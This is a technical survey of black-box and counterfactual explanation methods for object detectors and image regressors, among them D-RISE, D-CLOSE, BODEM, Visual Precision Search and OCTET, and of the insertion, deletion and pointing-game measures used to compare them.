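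This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than the pointing game, since the researchers knew of a cue the detector had learned. But they present individual pictures and do not count how often the maps found the marker. One picture is also ambiguous. The detector had labelled a hydrant as a bottle, which the researchers attribute to the hydrant's bottle-like top in the text but to the marker in the caption.

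The user study used 242 objects that both YOLOv3 and a much less accurate version, YOLOv3-Tiny, detected correctly. Thirty-two people compared the two detectors' D-RISE maps, with five responses per object. They preferred the more accurate detector's map in 50.2% of responses and the other detector's in 27.4%. Better detectors therefore tend to have maps that people find more convincing, but the study did not test whether the maps are faithful.

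The usual setting was 5,000 masks on a grid of 16 by 16 cells, which took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics card of the time. The same runs serve every detection in the image, so explaining many objects takes hardly longer than explaining one. A finer grid of 30 by 30 cells showed more detail but also more speckle, which takes more masks to remove.

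### Masks that follow the image

A grid of random cells does not follow the contents of the picture, so one cell may hide half a wheel and some of the road. Several later methods keep the comparison of boxes but change the masks. SODEx, from 2021, takes its masks from LIME. *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* (Truong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) explains that SODEx converts the detector's output into the score of a yes-or-no classifier for one object. LIME can then fit its linear model to that score to find a set of important superpixels.

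Truong and colleagues propose D-CLOSE, which uses D-RISE's similarity with superpixels of five sizes. It divides the image into 150, 300, 600, 1,200 and 2,400 segments, and draws 800 random masks at each level. At every level, it divides each pixel's total by the number of times that pixel was visible, so that no pixel gains from appearing in more masks. It then combines the five maps $S_1$ to $S_5$ step by step:

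$$A_1 = (S_1+S_2)\,S_2, \qquad A_k = (A_{k-1}+S_{k+1})\,S_{k+1}$$

The repeated multiplication exaggerates differences between regions. Leaving aside any rescaling between steps, a region that scores 0.8 at all five levels ends with 2.22 and one that scores 0.4 ends with 0.27, so a twofold difference becomes eightfold.

Tests of the separate parts on YOLOX show what each contributes. "Overall" is the insertion score minus the deletion score, in percentage points.

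| | Energy inside the box | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 11.2% | 76.9 |
| Superpixel masks | 12.3% | 87.3 |
| Superpixel masks and visibility correction | 13.4% | 87.4 |
| All of D-CLOSE | 35.5% | 88.1 |

Superpixels account for most of the improvement in faithfulness, while the combination step mainly makes the maps more compact. D-CLOSE took 70 seconds per object and D-RISE took 98.7, but D-CLOSE also ran the detector fewer times (4,000 versus 5,000), which would explain much of the difference.

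D-CLOSE's maps can still highlight an object's surroundings. In one photograph, YOLOX detected a bench that the annotators had not labelled, and the map highlighted mostly the ground. Truong and colleagues also show maps for foggy and dark street scenes and praise them for staying focused on the objects. Like PIEDet's maps, though, these maps cannot show that fog weakened a detection.

Andres and colleagues combined D-RISE's similarity with the multi-scale superpixel masks of MFPP, and called the result D-MFPP. They tested it with YOLOv8 on two robotics datasets. The standard software for YOLOv8 returns only the probability of each box's most likely class, so they had to drop the cosine and use

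$$s(d_t,d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\cdot O_j$$

In the kitchen example, the box labeled "oven" now scores higher (0.855) than the uncertain sink (0.72), so the mask gets a high weight even though the detector no longer reports a sink there. An analyst could avoid this by ignoring boxes with a different label, since the software returns each box's label.

D-MFPP needed fewer masks than D-RISE in some tests but not in others. Andres and colleagues used a version of the deletion test that counts only boxes in the right place. Lower scores are better. On pictures of people working beside a robot, D-MFPP scored 0.051 and D-RISE 0.070 with 500 masks. With 1,000 masks, D-MFPP did worse, scoring 0.068 to D-RISE's 0.052. This dataset had only 18 test images and the other had seven, so such differences are weak evidence for either method.

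The difference is much larger between D-RISE and methods that ignore position. On the second dataset, which shows several identical batteries on a table, the highest point of D-RISE's map fell on the right battery every time. The same was true in 31.9% of cases for LIME and 1.4% for RISE, because both produced one map for the whole class.

The same experiments show that a mask can be too small to reveal anything. Andres and colleagues slid a single square across the image, but neither of the two sizes they tried produced an explanation for detections of people. Presumably the detector could still recognize a person from the parts left visible, wherever the square was.

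### Explaining boxes without any scores

D-RISE and its variants need some measure of confidence. Moradi, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic explainable artificial intelligence for object detection in image data*, wanted a method for software testers, who may see only the coordinates of the boxes. Their method, BODEM, searches from coarse to fine:

1. Divide the image into blocks of 128 by 128 pixels.
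2. Hide a random block and half of its neighbours, then run the detector. Repeat until every block has served as the starting point.
3. Find the box closest to the original. The importance of the hidden blocks is 1 minus the IoU of the two boxes.
4. Average these values for each block, and discard blocks with a value of zero.
5. Halve the block size and repeat within the remaining area, down to blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. At these finer levels, blocks with higher values are more likely to serve as starting points, and a level can end once its masks have covered all the remaining blocks.

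If hiding a wheel moves a car's box so that the IoU falls to 0.7, each hidden block gets a score of 0.3 for that mask. At finer levels, BODEM adds 0.7 times the new average to 0.3 times the value from the previous level.

BODEM leaves most of the picture visible in every masked copy, whereas D-RISE hides about half of it. BODEM's copies are therefore closer to real photographs, but it can miss evidence when the detector has other evidence to rely on. For example, if the detector can place the sink's box using either the tap or the basin, hiding only one of them doesn't change the box. BODEM would then discard both at the first level unless some mask covered them together, and the finer levels cannot recover them.

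Moradi and colleagues compared BODEM with D-RISE and LIME on three detectors. For an SSD detector of road vehicles, BODEM scored 0.069 on deletion and 0.860 on insertion, compared with 0.102 and 0.728 for LIME and 0.137 and 0.605 for D-RISE. Results were similar for buttons and menus in screenshots and for aeroplanes in aerial photographs. Repeated runs of BODEM also agreed more closely than those of the other two methods. But the insertion and deletion tests measured only the overlap of boxes, which is what BODEM's own score measures.

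A method based on coordinates alone cannot explain why the detector chose a class. If a mask changes the label from "bus" to "truck" but the box doesn't move, the IoU is 1 and the hidden region gets no importance. BODEM did show, however, that context matters for position. In the screenshots, correct boxes around small controls such as checkboxes depended heavily on the area next to them, and small changes there could mislead the detector.

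### Explaining every object at once

In *You Only Explain Once*, Kelly, Chockler and colleagues (2023) explain each detection with a part of the object that is enough for the detector to return the same label, rather than with a score for every pixel. Their method builds on ReX, an earlier tool for classifiers that ranks pixels by causal responsibility. A part of the image has responsibility 1 if it is enough on its own to produce the label, and 1/5 if the smallest sufficient set containing it has five parts.

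Running ReX separately for each object takes many queries. The new method divides all the detected boxes into parts and reveals, say, the upper left part of every box in a single masked image. It tries further parts and combinations until it has a sufficient set for every object, discards the rest and subdivides what remains. After several rounds with different random divisions, it adds pixels back in order of responsibility until the detector returns the right label. The table gives the average number of runs of the detector per image:

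| Detector | Objects in the image | ReX on each object | All objects together | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 10 | 2,071 | 271 | 7.6 times |
| YOLO | 20 | 3,864 | 321 | 12.0 times |
| SSD | 10 | 2,069 | 483 | 4.3 times |
| SSD | 13 | 2,338 | 522 | 4.5 times |
| Faster R-CNN | 10 | 530 | 170 | 3.1 times |
| Faster R-CNN | 20 | 4,358 | 751 | 5.8 times |

Kelly and colleagues claim at least a tenfold speed-up, but their results show this only for YOLO with 20 objects. They also state that no black-box tool for detectors existed, although D-RISE had appeared three years earlier and explains all the objects in an image with one set of runs. Their 271 runs are still far fewer than the 5,000 masks D-RISE usually uses. However, the user gets only one sufficient part per object, and these parts were 21% to 53% larger than those from ReX. The part may also be surprising; for example, the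 explanation for a person in one picture was a foot.

The more important restriction is that the method can only name evidence inside the detected boxes. It masks everything outside them and never lets an explanation extend beyond the box, on the grounds that the box contains all the information needed for the label. The sink example contradicts this assumption, because a detector that relies on the tap may not recognise the basin alone, and the method could never list the tap as part of the reason. Although the method needs no access to the model's internals, it can no more identify the wet road as a reason than a list of objects can.

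### Searching for a small set of regions

Visual Precision Search also looks for small sets of regions, but it searches the whole image. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, divide the picture into 100 superpixels and rank them by adding one at a time. Let $v(S)$ be the best product of IoU and class confidence among all candidate boxes when only the regions in $S$ are visible, and let $V$ be the set of all regions. At each step, the search adds the region that gives the highest value of

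$$F(S) = v(S) + \big[1 - v(V\setminus S)\big]$$

The first term, the clue score, is high if the chosen regions are enough to detect the object. The term in brackets, the collaboration score, is high if the detector fails without them.

Suppose a detector finds a bicycle with a score of 0.8 only if both wheels are visible. Revealing only one wheel gives a detection score of 0, so that wheel's clue score is 0. But hiding it lowers the detection score from 0.8 to 0, which raises the collaboration score by 0.8. If either wheel is enough, hiding one changes nothing, but revealing one raises the clue score by 0.8. In both cases the sum rises by 0.8 and the search picks a wheel first. Removing one object at a time, as in the braking examples, would have missed the wheels' importance in the second case.

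The two terms also correspond closely to the insertion and deletion tests, so good results on those tests are partly expected. The table shows them for the text-guided detector Grounding DINO on correctly detected COCO objects:

| | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 0.310 | 0.0519 |
| D-RISE | 0.441 | 0.0402 |
| Search with the clue score only | 0.537 | 0.0799 |
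| Search with the collaboration score only | 0.363 | 0.0378 |
| Search with both | 0.546 | 0.0375 |

Chen and colleagues attribute ODAM's poor result to Grounding DINO's design, which mixes text and image features, so the gradients reflect both. A method that uses only the model's output does not have this problem.

They also applied the search to the detector's mistakes. For misclassified objects, they looked for a set of regions that would produce the right class if everything else were masked. The search found one for 69.7% of these objects in COCO, compared with 50.3% for D-RISE. For missed objects, the figures were 41.3% and 26.9%. The masked regions were often in the background. In one example, a corkboard seemed to have interfered with detecting a missed object. This suggests that surroundings caused many of the errors, although masking also makes the image unusual, which alone could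 change a label.

The search is slow. With 100 regions, it compares 5,050 sets and runs the detector twice for each, once with the set visible and once with it hidden. That takes 10,100 runs per detection if the software reuses none of them. Doubling the number of regions roughly quadruples the number of runs, although Chen and colleagues found that finer divisions gave better insertion scores.

A search that adds one region at a time can also start in the wrong place. Suppose the detector recognises the bicycle from its two wheels together, or from its saddle and handlebars together. Revealing any one of these parts gives a score of 0, and hiding any one leaves the other pair intact, so all four parts look as irrelevant as the wall behind them. Chen and colleagues prove that their search reaches at least 63% of the best possible value of $F$, but the proof holds only if a region never adds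 more to a larger set than to a smaller one. The bicycle example breaks this condition, because the second wheel adds 0.8 after the first added nothing.

The final heat map can mislead as well. The first region in the ranking gets a fixed score, and each later region gets the previous region's score minus the absolute change in $F$. In the case where the detector needs both wheels, the first wheel gets 0, and the second wheel and the wall both get −0.8, so the second wheel looks no more important than the wall. The order in which the search chose the regions is a better guide to their importance than the colours.

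### Measuring how regions work together

The bicycle examples turn on combinations, and Shapley values can measure those directly. VX-CODE, which Chen and colleagues mention as a related method, picks image patches by greedy search and uses SHAP to judge them. An ordinary Shapley value divides a joint effect among the regions involved. The Shapley interaction index instead measures how much of the effect two regions have only as a pair. For regions $i$ and $j$ among $n$,

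$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the effect of adding both regions minus the sum of their separate effects, and the formula averages this difference over the possible combinations of other regions. If the detector needs both wheels and nothing else matters, the index for the wheels is 0.8. If either wheel is enough, the index is −0.8, because the second wheel adds nothing once the first is visible.

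For the bicycle with two alternative pairs, the index is 0.53 for the two wheels, 0.53 for the saddle and handlebars, and −0.27 for a wheel and the saddle. The index therefore identifies the pairs that the one-step search could not find. It could also show that a wet road affects braking only when a pedestrian is present. As with ordinary Shapley values, exact calculation is impractical for 100 regions, so it is necessary to sample combinations or restrict the search to a few promising regions.

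### What the detector has to return

None of these methods needs gradients or feature maps, but they differ in what they need from the output:

| | Output needed | Can it mark regions outside the box? |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE and D-CLOSE | Boxes, class probabilities and, where available, objectness | Yes |
| D-MFPP, as tested on YOLOv8 | Boxes and one confidence score each | Yes |
| BODEM | Boxes only | Yes |
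| *You Only Explain Once* | Boxes and labels | No |
| Visual Precision Search | Boxes and class confidences, preferably including weak candidates | Yes |

Low-confidence boxes matter because a filtered list hides gradual changes in confidence. In the earlier fog example, the pedestrian vanished from the list after a moderate loss of confidence because the threshold was 0.50. If the software returned boxes without scores, a mask that lowered the confidence to 0.51 would appear to have no effect. For this reason, Chen and colleagues allowed D-RISE to use low-confidence boxes in their comparison.

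Some newer detectors don't return confidence scores. Florence-2, for example, is a multimodal language model that generates object categories and coordinates in response to a text prompt. Chen and colleagues therefore had to rely on box overlap alone when they ran their search on Florence-2, and they note that the search's guarantee assumes unfiltered boxes with confidence scores. The search still outperformed D-RISE on COCO, scoring 0.776 against 0.748 on insertion (higher is better) and 0.048 against 0.097 on deletion (lower is better).

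Random masking can make up for some of the missing information. If a tap makes a sink easier to detect, the sink's box will survive more often in copies where the tap is visible, even if the detector never outputs a confidence score. With 5,000 masks, about 2,500 copies show the tap, and the survival rate estimated from them has a standard error of at most 0.01. A search that adds one region at a time compares single outputs instead of averages. When many regions leave the box exactly where it was, these comparisons don't show which region brought the detector closest to losing the object.

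## The case for one method across all classifiers and regressors in a domain

Each change in what a detector returns, from full class probabilities to bare boxes, called for a different version of the explanation method. Organisations that run many models face the same problem on a larger scale. A hospital might use one model to detect fractures in spine scans, another to grade their severity and a third to estimate bone density. All three work in the same domain, which here means a kind of image, such as spine scans or street scenes, on which people train many models. There is a case for explaining all three with one method, chosen to suit the images rather than any one model's architecture.

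### The premises

A model may rely on any part of an image, such as the background behind an object or the tap above a sink. An explanation method for a whole domain therefore can't limit its units to a fixed list of objects.

Models also change more often than the images do. A team may replace a convolutional network with a transformer while the cameras and the roads stay the same. If the explanation method has to change too, an engineer cannot tell whether a difference between the old and new heat maps comes from the model or the method.

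Some models are available only as a service that accepts images and returns results. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes how regulators and consumers examine a driving system after an accident to find out whether its decision was the cause. An outside investigator may have to do this for several manufacturers without access to any model's weights. This premise does not apply to a team that explains only its own models.

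The remaining premise is that models can be compared if they are explained in the same way. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues tested this in *STEEX* on three classifiers that label faces as young or not young. They trained one on images with only the top part visible, one with only the middle and one with only the bottom, so they knew which part each relied on. Using the same image generator for all three, they edited faces until the classifier changed its answer, then measured how much each part of the image had changed. Relative to the average across the three, edits for the "top" classifier most affected hats, hair and background; edits for the "middle" classifier most affected noses, glasses and eyes; and edits for the "bottom" classifier most affected necks, necklaces and clothes. The explanations correctly distinguished the three models, although real competitors would differ much less.

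Random masking, as in LIME and RISE, meets all the requirements that follow from these premises, but it relies on the model's outputs for damaged images. An image generator can make realistic changes instead.

### What changes when the output is a number

A counterfactual explanation of a classifier is complete when the edit changes the predicted class. A regressor has no classes, so the analyst has to choose a target value. If a model estimates someone's age as 50, the analyst could ask what would change the estimate to 49, 42 or 80.

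*Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) builds on work by Letzgus and colleagues, who use the term "reference value" for the number from which an explanation measures change. In one of their examples, a buyer asks why an item costs 1,200 dollars instead of the usual 1,000. The explanation must account for the 200-dollar difference, so its scores are in dollars, and features that lower the price get negative scores.

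Suppose an age regressor predicts 50 for a photograph of a 42-year-old woman and 35 for a plain grey image. Shapley values with the grey image as the baseline would divide up the 15-year difference between the two predictions, although the interesting quantity is the eight-year overestimate. With 42 as the reference value, an explanation might attribute seven years to her glasses, four to her grey hair and minus three to her smooth skin. A heat map that showed only the size of each influence would not show that her skin brought the estimate closer to her true age.

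### One generator for many models

The most direct way to explain every classifier and regressor in a domain is to train one image generator and reuse it. Both methods described next use a diffusion autoencoder. A diffusion model learns to produce images by removing noise in small steps, and an autoencoder compresses an image into a code from which it can rebuild the image. The combination stores the main content of each image in a semantic code, such as a list of 512 numbers, and the fine detail in a second code. It can be trained on unlabeled images.

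An explanation then takes four steps:

1. Encode the image.
2. Move the semantic code until the model's output approaches the target.
3. Decode the new code into an image.
4. Check that the model gives the intended output for this image and that the visible change makes sense.

Training the generator does not involve the model being explained, so the same generator can be used to explain other models. Ha and Bender used a generator that other researchers had trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, and applied it to a different collection, CelebA-HQ. It worked without modification because the two collections crop faces similarly.

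### Editing faces to explain an age regressor

Ha and Bender trained their regressor on a set of more than 500,000 face images with known ages. With $z$ for the original semantic code, $z'$ for the edited one, $r$ for the regressor and $\tilde y$ for the reference value, their method looks for the code that solves

$$\min_{z'}\; \big(r(\mathrm{dec}(z'))-\tilde y\big)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z'-z\rVert_1$$

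The first term pulls the estimate towards the reference value, and the second penalises large changes to the code. The search stops when the estimate is within 0.05 of the reference value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is five years if 1 stands for 100 years.

Another version changes the pixels directly and uses a diffusion model to filter out patterns that don't occur in photographs. The reference value was 80 for faces labelled young and 10 for faces labelled old.

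| | Editing pixels | Editing the semantic code |
|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement with a second regressor (lower is better) | 0.260 | 0.184 |
| Fréchet inception distance (lower is more realistic) | 30.9 | 26.7 |
| Edited faces that software matched to the same person | 93.1% | 80.1% |
| Average number of facial attributes changed, out of 40 | 2.68 | 3.61 |

The second regressor tests for adversarial examples, which are tiny changes that alter one model's output but that a person wouldn't notice. Ha and Bender chose the tolerance of 0.05 because it was close to the regressors' usual error. Two regressors that each have an average error of 0.05 can differ by at most 0.10 on average, so disagreements of 0.184 and 0.260 suggest that part of each edit worked only on the model it was made for.

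Low disagreement is not always good, however. If one regressor has a fault that another lacks, a faithful explanation of the first should reveal the fault and would differ from an explanation of the second.

One such fault involved glasses, which the method often added to make young faces look old. This could have been an artifact of the generator, so Ha and Bender used a separate image editor to add glasses to the original photographs and ran the regressor again. The estimated age rose by about seven years on average, by at least about five, and by eleven in one case. This is much better evidence than the counterfactual alone, because the editor changed only the area around the eyes. The effect seemed larger for men, but Ha and Bender tested only a small selection of faces.

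For another face, with an estimated age of 20, the reference values were 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80. Moving from 20 to 40 mainly added an earring. By 60, the jaw and neck had changed, wrinkles had appeared and the hair had thinned. By 80, the lips and eyebrows were thinner too. A single list of features important for "age" would not show that different features matter in different parts of the range.

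Editing the semantic code also makes unintended changes to the image. In the same example, the edit towards 10 darkened the whole picture. In a synthetic test, the regressor estimated how red a small square was, so the correct edit would have changed only the square's colour. The average change to the background was 0.032 with the semantic code and 0.012 with pixel editing. Pixel editing also brought the square closer to its target colour.

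### Shared codes for medical scans

Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, applied the same kind of generator to spine, eye, brain and chest images. They trained the chest X-ray generator on 166,512 unlabelled images, then used its codes for four tasks: lung opacity, pneumonia, an enlarged heart and the severity of fluid in the lungs.

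Their method fits a linear classifier to the semantic codes. The classifier separates healthy from diseased cases with a flat boundary, and the signed distance of a code $w$ from this boundary indicates severity. With $n$ for the direction at right angles to the boundary and $b$ for a constant,

$$\mathrm{dist}(w) = \frac{n\cdot w+b}{\lVert n\rVert}, \qquad w_{\mathrm{new}} = w - 2\,\mathrm{dist}(w)\,\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}$$

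The second formula reflects the code to the same distance on the other side of the boundary. The published version omits the required direction $n/\lVert n\rVert$. For graded diseases, a linear regression converts distance into a grade. If healthy vertebrae lay at −2 on average and the most severe fractures, grade 3, at 4, each grade would correspond to two units. To show a healthy vertebra as grade 2, the software would move its code by four units and decode the result.

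This makes good use of scarce labels. Of 12,019 images of vertebrae, 1,248 showed a fracture, and only 220 of those had a severity grade. A linear classifier on the codes detected fractures with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for DenseNet121, a standard network trained on the labelled images directly. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fractured case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one.) The linear method was weaker at grading severity, with an F1 score between 0.42 and 0.51 depending on its settings, compared with 0.65 for DenseNet121.

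On signs of diabetic eye disease, the codes did slightly better than DenseNet121, with an AUC of 0.83 against 0.81. That dataset has only 1,200 images, and the researchers trained DenseNet121 from scratch, which puts a large network at a disadvantage.

The counterfactual images showed some errors. In one image, the central vertebra stayed the same while the one above it collapsed, which suggests that the model had confused the two. A clinician who reviewed other examples found that a spinal disc edited to the worst grade, V, looked more like grade II. Edits from diseased to healthy eyes added blur, and one edit removed only part of the swelling around a brain tumour.

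These explanations describe linear models that take the generator's codes as input. A hospital that already uses a DenseNet would learn how its images vary with disease, but not what its own model relies on. The study therefore supports the claim that one generator can serve many tasks, but does not establish whether the generator can explain a model that does not use its codes.

### STEEX and OCTET on street scenes

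Street scenes are harder to generate than faces or single vertebrae because they contain many objects in varying positions. STEEX deals with this by keeping the layout fixed. It segments the image into 20 classes, such as road, car and building, and gives each class one code for its appearance. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, instead represent the scene as 40 "blobs", elliptical regions that the generator learns to use without labels. Each blob $k$ has five numbers $\phi_k$ for its position, size, shape and rotation, and a list of numbers $\psi_k$ for its appearance. If $q$ marks the values for the original image, OCTET measures the size of an edit as

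$$\sum_{k=1}^{40} \lVert \phi_k-\phi_k^q\rVert_1 + \lVert \psi_k-\psi_k^q\rVert_1$$

which favours edits that change a few blobs and leave the rest alone.

| | STEEX | OCTET |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Classes in a segmentation | Blobs, ideally one per element of the scene |
| Labels for training the generator | Segmentations of 10,000 images | None |
| Possible changes | Appearance only | Appearance, position, size, adding and removing |
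| Can one car change without the others? | No | Yes |

Both research groups explained classifiers trained on the driving dataset of Xu and colleagues. STEEX showed that green or red gleams on building fronts were enough to change the decision to "move forward" or "stop", which a list of road users could not have revealed. The user can also restrict the edit to chosen classes. In one scene, changing only the traffic light to green made the model output "move forward", even though a stopped car blocked the way.

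STEEX could in principle make a road look wet, but only the whole road at once, because the class has a single code. It also cannot move a car or add a lane marking. OCTET can do both, so it can explain decisions that depend on something being absent. For a model that predicted a left turn was possible, OCTET showed that moving a parked car closer or adding a double line would reverse the decision. In another scene, adding a second vehicle with its brake lights on made the model output "stop", which it had not done before. Removing objects one at a time could not have revealed either cause.

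Zemni and colleagues also explained a segmentation model that marks where a car can drive. They drew the output they wanted and replaced the classification loss with a segmentation loss. The resulting images suggested that the model marks a lane as drivable across a broken white line but not across a double yellow line. A squared-error loss, as in the age study, should adapt the method to models that predict a steering angle, though they did not try this.

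Forty people took part in OCTET's user study. All saw street images with the output of a classifier for "turn right", and half also saw OCTET's counterfactuals. The researchers had trained the classifier so that cars on the left could affect its output. Participants then predicted its output for new images. Those who had seen counterfactuals were right 70% of the time, and the others 52.5%. When asked to describe the model, 13 of the 20 who had seen counterfactuals mentioned the left side, and none of the others did. The study compared counterfactuals with no explanation, so it does not show that they work better than heat maps.

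### How far "any model" holds

All these edits to faces and street scenes depend on gradients, which are passed back through the model and the generator to determine how to change the latent code. The methods are therefore model-specific, though less narrowly than most, since they need only the gradient of the output with respect to the image, which both convolutional networks and transformers provide. OCTET also needs the model's intermediate features, which it compares between the original and reconstructed images.

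The requirement excludes many detection-based models. If the decision stage receives a finished list of boxes, the gradient stops at the confidence threshold, as in the earlier example of the pedestrian in fog. The requirement also excludes any model that the analyst can only query. In principle, the analyst could estimate the gradient by changing each number in the code slightly and rerunning the model. But with 512 numbers, one estimate takes 513 runs and a 100-step search takes 51,300, each on a newly decoded image.

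Some methods avoid gradients and need less computation. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) mentions two, both from 2024. Jeanneret and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to explain models without access to their internals. Sobieski and Biecek searched the codes of a diffusion autoencoder for directions that change a classifier's decision across many images.

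In an approach similar to the medical method, an analyst could encode a thousand images, record the outside model's output for each, and fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the codes. The coefficients give a direction in which to move an image's code to change the output. The linear model may be wrong, but that does little harm if the analyst runs the outside model on the decoded images and keeps only the edits that change its output as intended.

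Some generators must be retrained for each model they explain. In *SAFE*, Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023) object that a person who chooses which classes STEEX may edit can miss a smaller change elsewhere, so they use Grad-CAM to select the regions instead. Their generator receives the explained model's Grad-CAM map during training, and a loss term penalises changes where the map is low. If Grad-CAM gave the wet road a low score, the generator would learn not to change it.

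### What a generator cannot show

A generator can produce only what it learned from its training images. If a street generator's training images contain no fog, its counterfactuals won't either, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that fog has no effect on the model being explained. Older generators often cannot represent a street scene at all. When Jacob and colleagues trained DiVE, an earlier counterfactual method, on driving images, its reconstructions were almost uniformly grey.

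Generators also reproduce coincidences in the data. When Atad and colleagues pushed a vertebra's code further in the healthy direction, part of a lung appeared beside the vertebra. Fractures are less common in the upper spine, next to the lungs, so the edit had in effect moved the vertebra up the back. The researchers interpret this as a bias in the model, but it might also arise because the generator's codes do not separate a vertebra's health from its position. Pasting a lung into the original scan, as Ha and Bender did with glasses, would help to distinguish these explanations.

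A generator can remove evidence from an image even before any edit is made. Atad and colleagues compared their diffusion autoencoder with StyleGAN2, an older type of generator, whose reconstructions looked much like the originals but had mostly lost the cavity that showed the fracture. An analyst should therefore run the model being explained on the reconstruction before editing it. If an age estimate falls from 50 to 46 at this stage, four years of any later difference from the original estimate are due to the reconstruction rather than the edit.

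### What inputs and outputs leave out

Browne and Swift raise a more fundamental objection. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. Both solve

$$\min_{x'}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M(x'),y\big) + \lambda\, d(x,x')$$

where $M$ is the model, $y$ the desired output and $d$ the distance from the original image $x$. Yet people find one kind of solution informative and the other baffling. Browne and Swift conclude that the difference lies in what the changes mean, and that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret their hidden layers.

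Generators offer a partial answer because they restrict the search to images with recognisable content. But the meaning of that content comes from the generator rather than the model being explained. Permitting only realistic edits can also hide what the model depends on. If an invisible pattern of pixels can make a driving model stop, for example, the method will never reveal that dependence.

A method that uses only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish models that produce the same outputs in different ways. If two models give the same braking score for every possible image, but only one first builds a list of objects, the method must explain both identically. This is harmless for a regulator who wants to know when the car brakes, but an engineer who has to repair one of the models needs to know which part to change.

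The explanations can also be hard to read, because a counterfactual leaves the viewer to spot the difference between two pictures, whereas a list containing "pedestrian, 0.7" shows the evidence directly. In the OCTET study, seven of the 20 people who saw counterfactuals failed to mention the left side. In an example from Sobieski and colleagues, a method changed a photograph of a jay until a classifier labelled it a bulbul, another bird. The edit altered the head, the feathers, the branch and the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change mattered, and viewers may see what they expect.

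One proposal is to allow changes only inside a chosen region, such as the head. If the label still changes, editing the head was sufficient to change it. The accompanying software can also choose the region automatically. It scores the pixels with gradients, adds up the scores in squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and keeps the highest-scoring squares, for example those that make up the top 5% of the image. This makes the result easier to read but further restricts which evidence the explanation can include.

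### When a narrower method is the better choice

If the decision stage receives only a list of objects, removing them one at a time takes less computation than training a generator and can cover the stage's entire input. It also suits questions about a particular road user, such as whether the car would have stopped without the cyclist.

Methods tied to an architecture are better suited to large volumes of images. In the age study, every step of the search needed a new image, and decoding each one took ten passes through the diffusion network. A detection transformer produces an attention map in a fraction of a second. Tracing a fault to a particular layer also requires access to the model's internals. A developer free to retrain a detector can build the scores into it, as PIEDet does.

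Whether a generator is worth training depends on how many models will share it. Atad and colleagues trained theirs for 12 million steps, which is hard to justify for a single classifier that already provides gradients. A domain may have too few images to train a good generator, in which case an analyst would do better to mask regions or edit a few images by hand.

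## What measured comparisons show

An engineer choosing among these methods would want to compare them on the same detector and the same images. Speed is easy to compare this way, but faithfulness is harder because there is no list of correct explanations to check against. Researchers have devised many substitute measures, and two of them can rank the same methods in opposite orders. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use such measures, and sorted the measures into 41 groups.

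### Three methods on two detectors

*ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) compared D-CLOSE, G-CAME and D-RISE on two detectors, YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, and two datasets, COCO and PASCAL VOC 2012. D-CLOSE and D-RISE rerun the detector on masked copies of the image, and each used 2,000 masks. G-CAME weights the detector's feature maps by gradients, then fades out areas far from the object's centre. All experiments ran on one Nvidia T4 graphics card. The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN on COCO.

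| | D-CLOSE | G-CAME | D-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.912 | 0.718 | 0.867 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.049 | 0.169 | 0.152 |
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.863 | 0.549 | 0.715 |
| Highest point inside the box (pointing game) | 88.49% | 96.13% | 84.12% |
| Energy inside the box | 36.13% | 70.11% | 20.74% |
| Seconds per explanation | 71.42 | 0.54 | 99.11 |

G-CAME was more than 130 times as fast as D-CLOSE. It also had the best pointing game score and the worst insertion minus deletion score for all four combinations of detector and dataset. D-CLOSE beat D-RISE on both measures every time, though for YOLOX on PASCAL VOC its lead on insertion minus deletion was only 0.676 to 0.672.

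Nguyen and colleagues call this a toy experiment and list the small number of methods and measures among its limitations. Some of these researchers had helped develop methods in the comparison. The paper gives no error margins and does not include a random map to show what score a useless explanation would get.

### Why the pointing game favours maps confined to the object

The pointing game and its energy-based version rest on the assumption that the labelled region contains the evidence for the decision. Nguyen and colleagues state this assumption. Petsiuk and colleagues had pointed out in 2020 that it fails for a detector that relies on context, because a faithful map of such a detector should highlight the context.

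An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. A detector's confidence in a boat is 0.10 when the whole image is masked. The boat adds 0.30 and a patch of water next to its box adds 0.50, so the full image scores 0.90. One map gives both regions their true scores. Another gives the boat the same score but reduces the water's score to zero. For insertion and deletion, an examiner adds or removes the two regions in order of their scores.

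| | Map of both regions | Map of the boat only |
|---|---|---|
| Highest point inside the box | No | Yes |
| Energy inside the box | 37.5% | 100% |
| Insertion | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Deletion | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The correct map scores better than the other map on insertion and deletion but worse on both location measures. G-CAME's Gaussian step makes the first kind of map closely resemble the second, which raises its location scores.

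The experiment with YOLOX and Faster R-CNN does not show how often this happened, because nobody checked which detections depended on context. A low location score is not evidence of faithfulness either, because random noise outside the box lowers the score just as correct background evidence does.

### Why insertion and deletion favour masking

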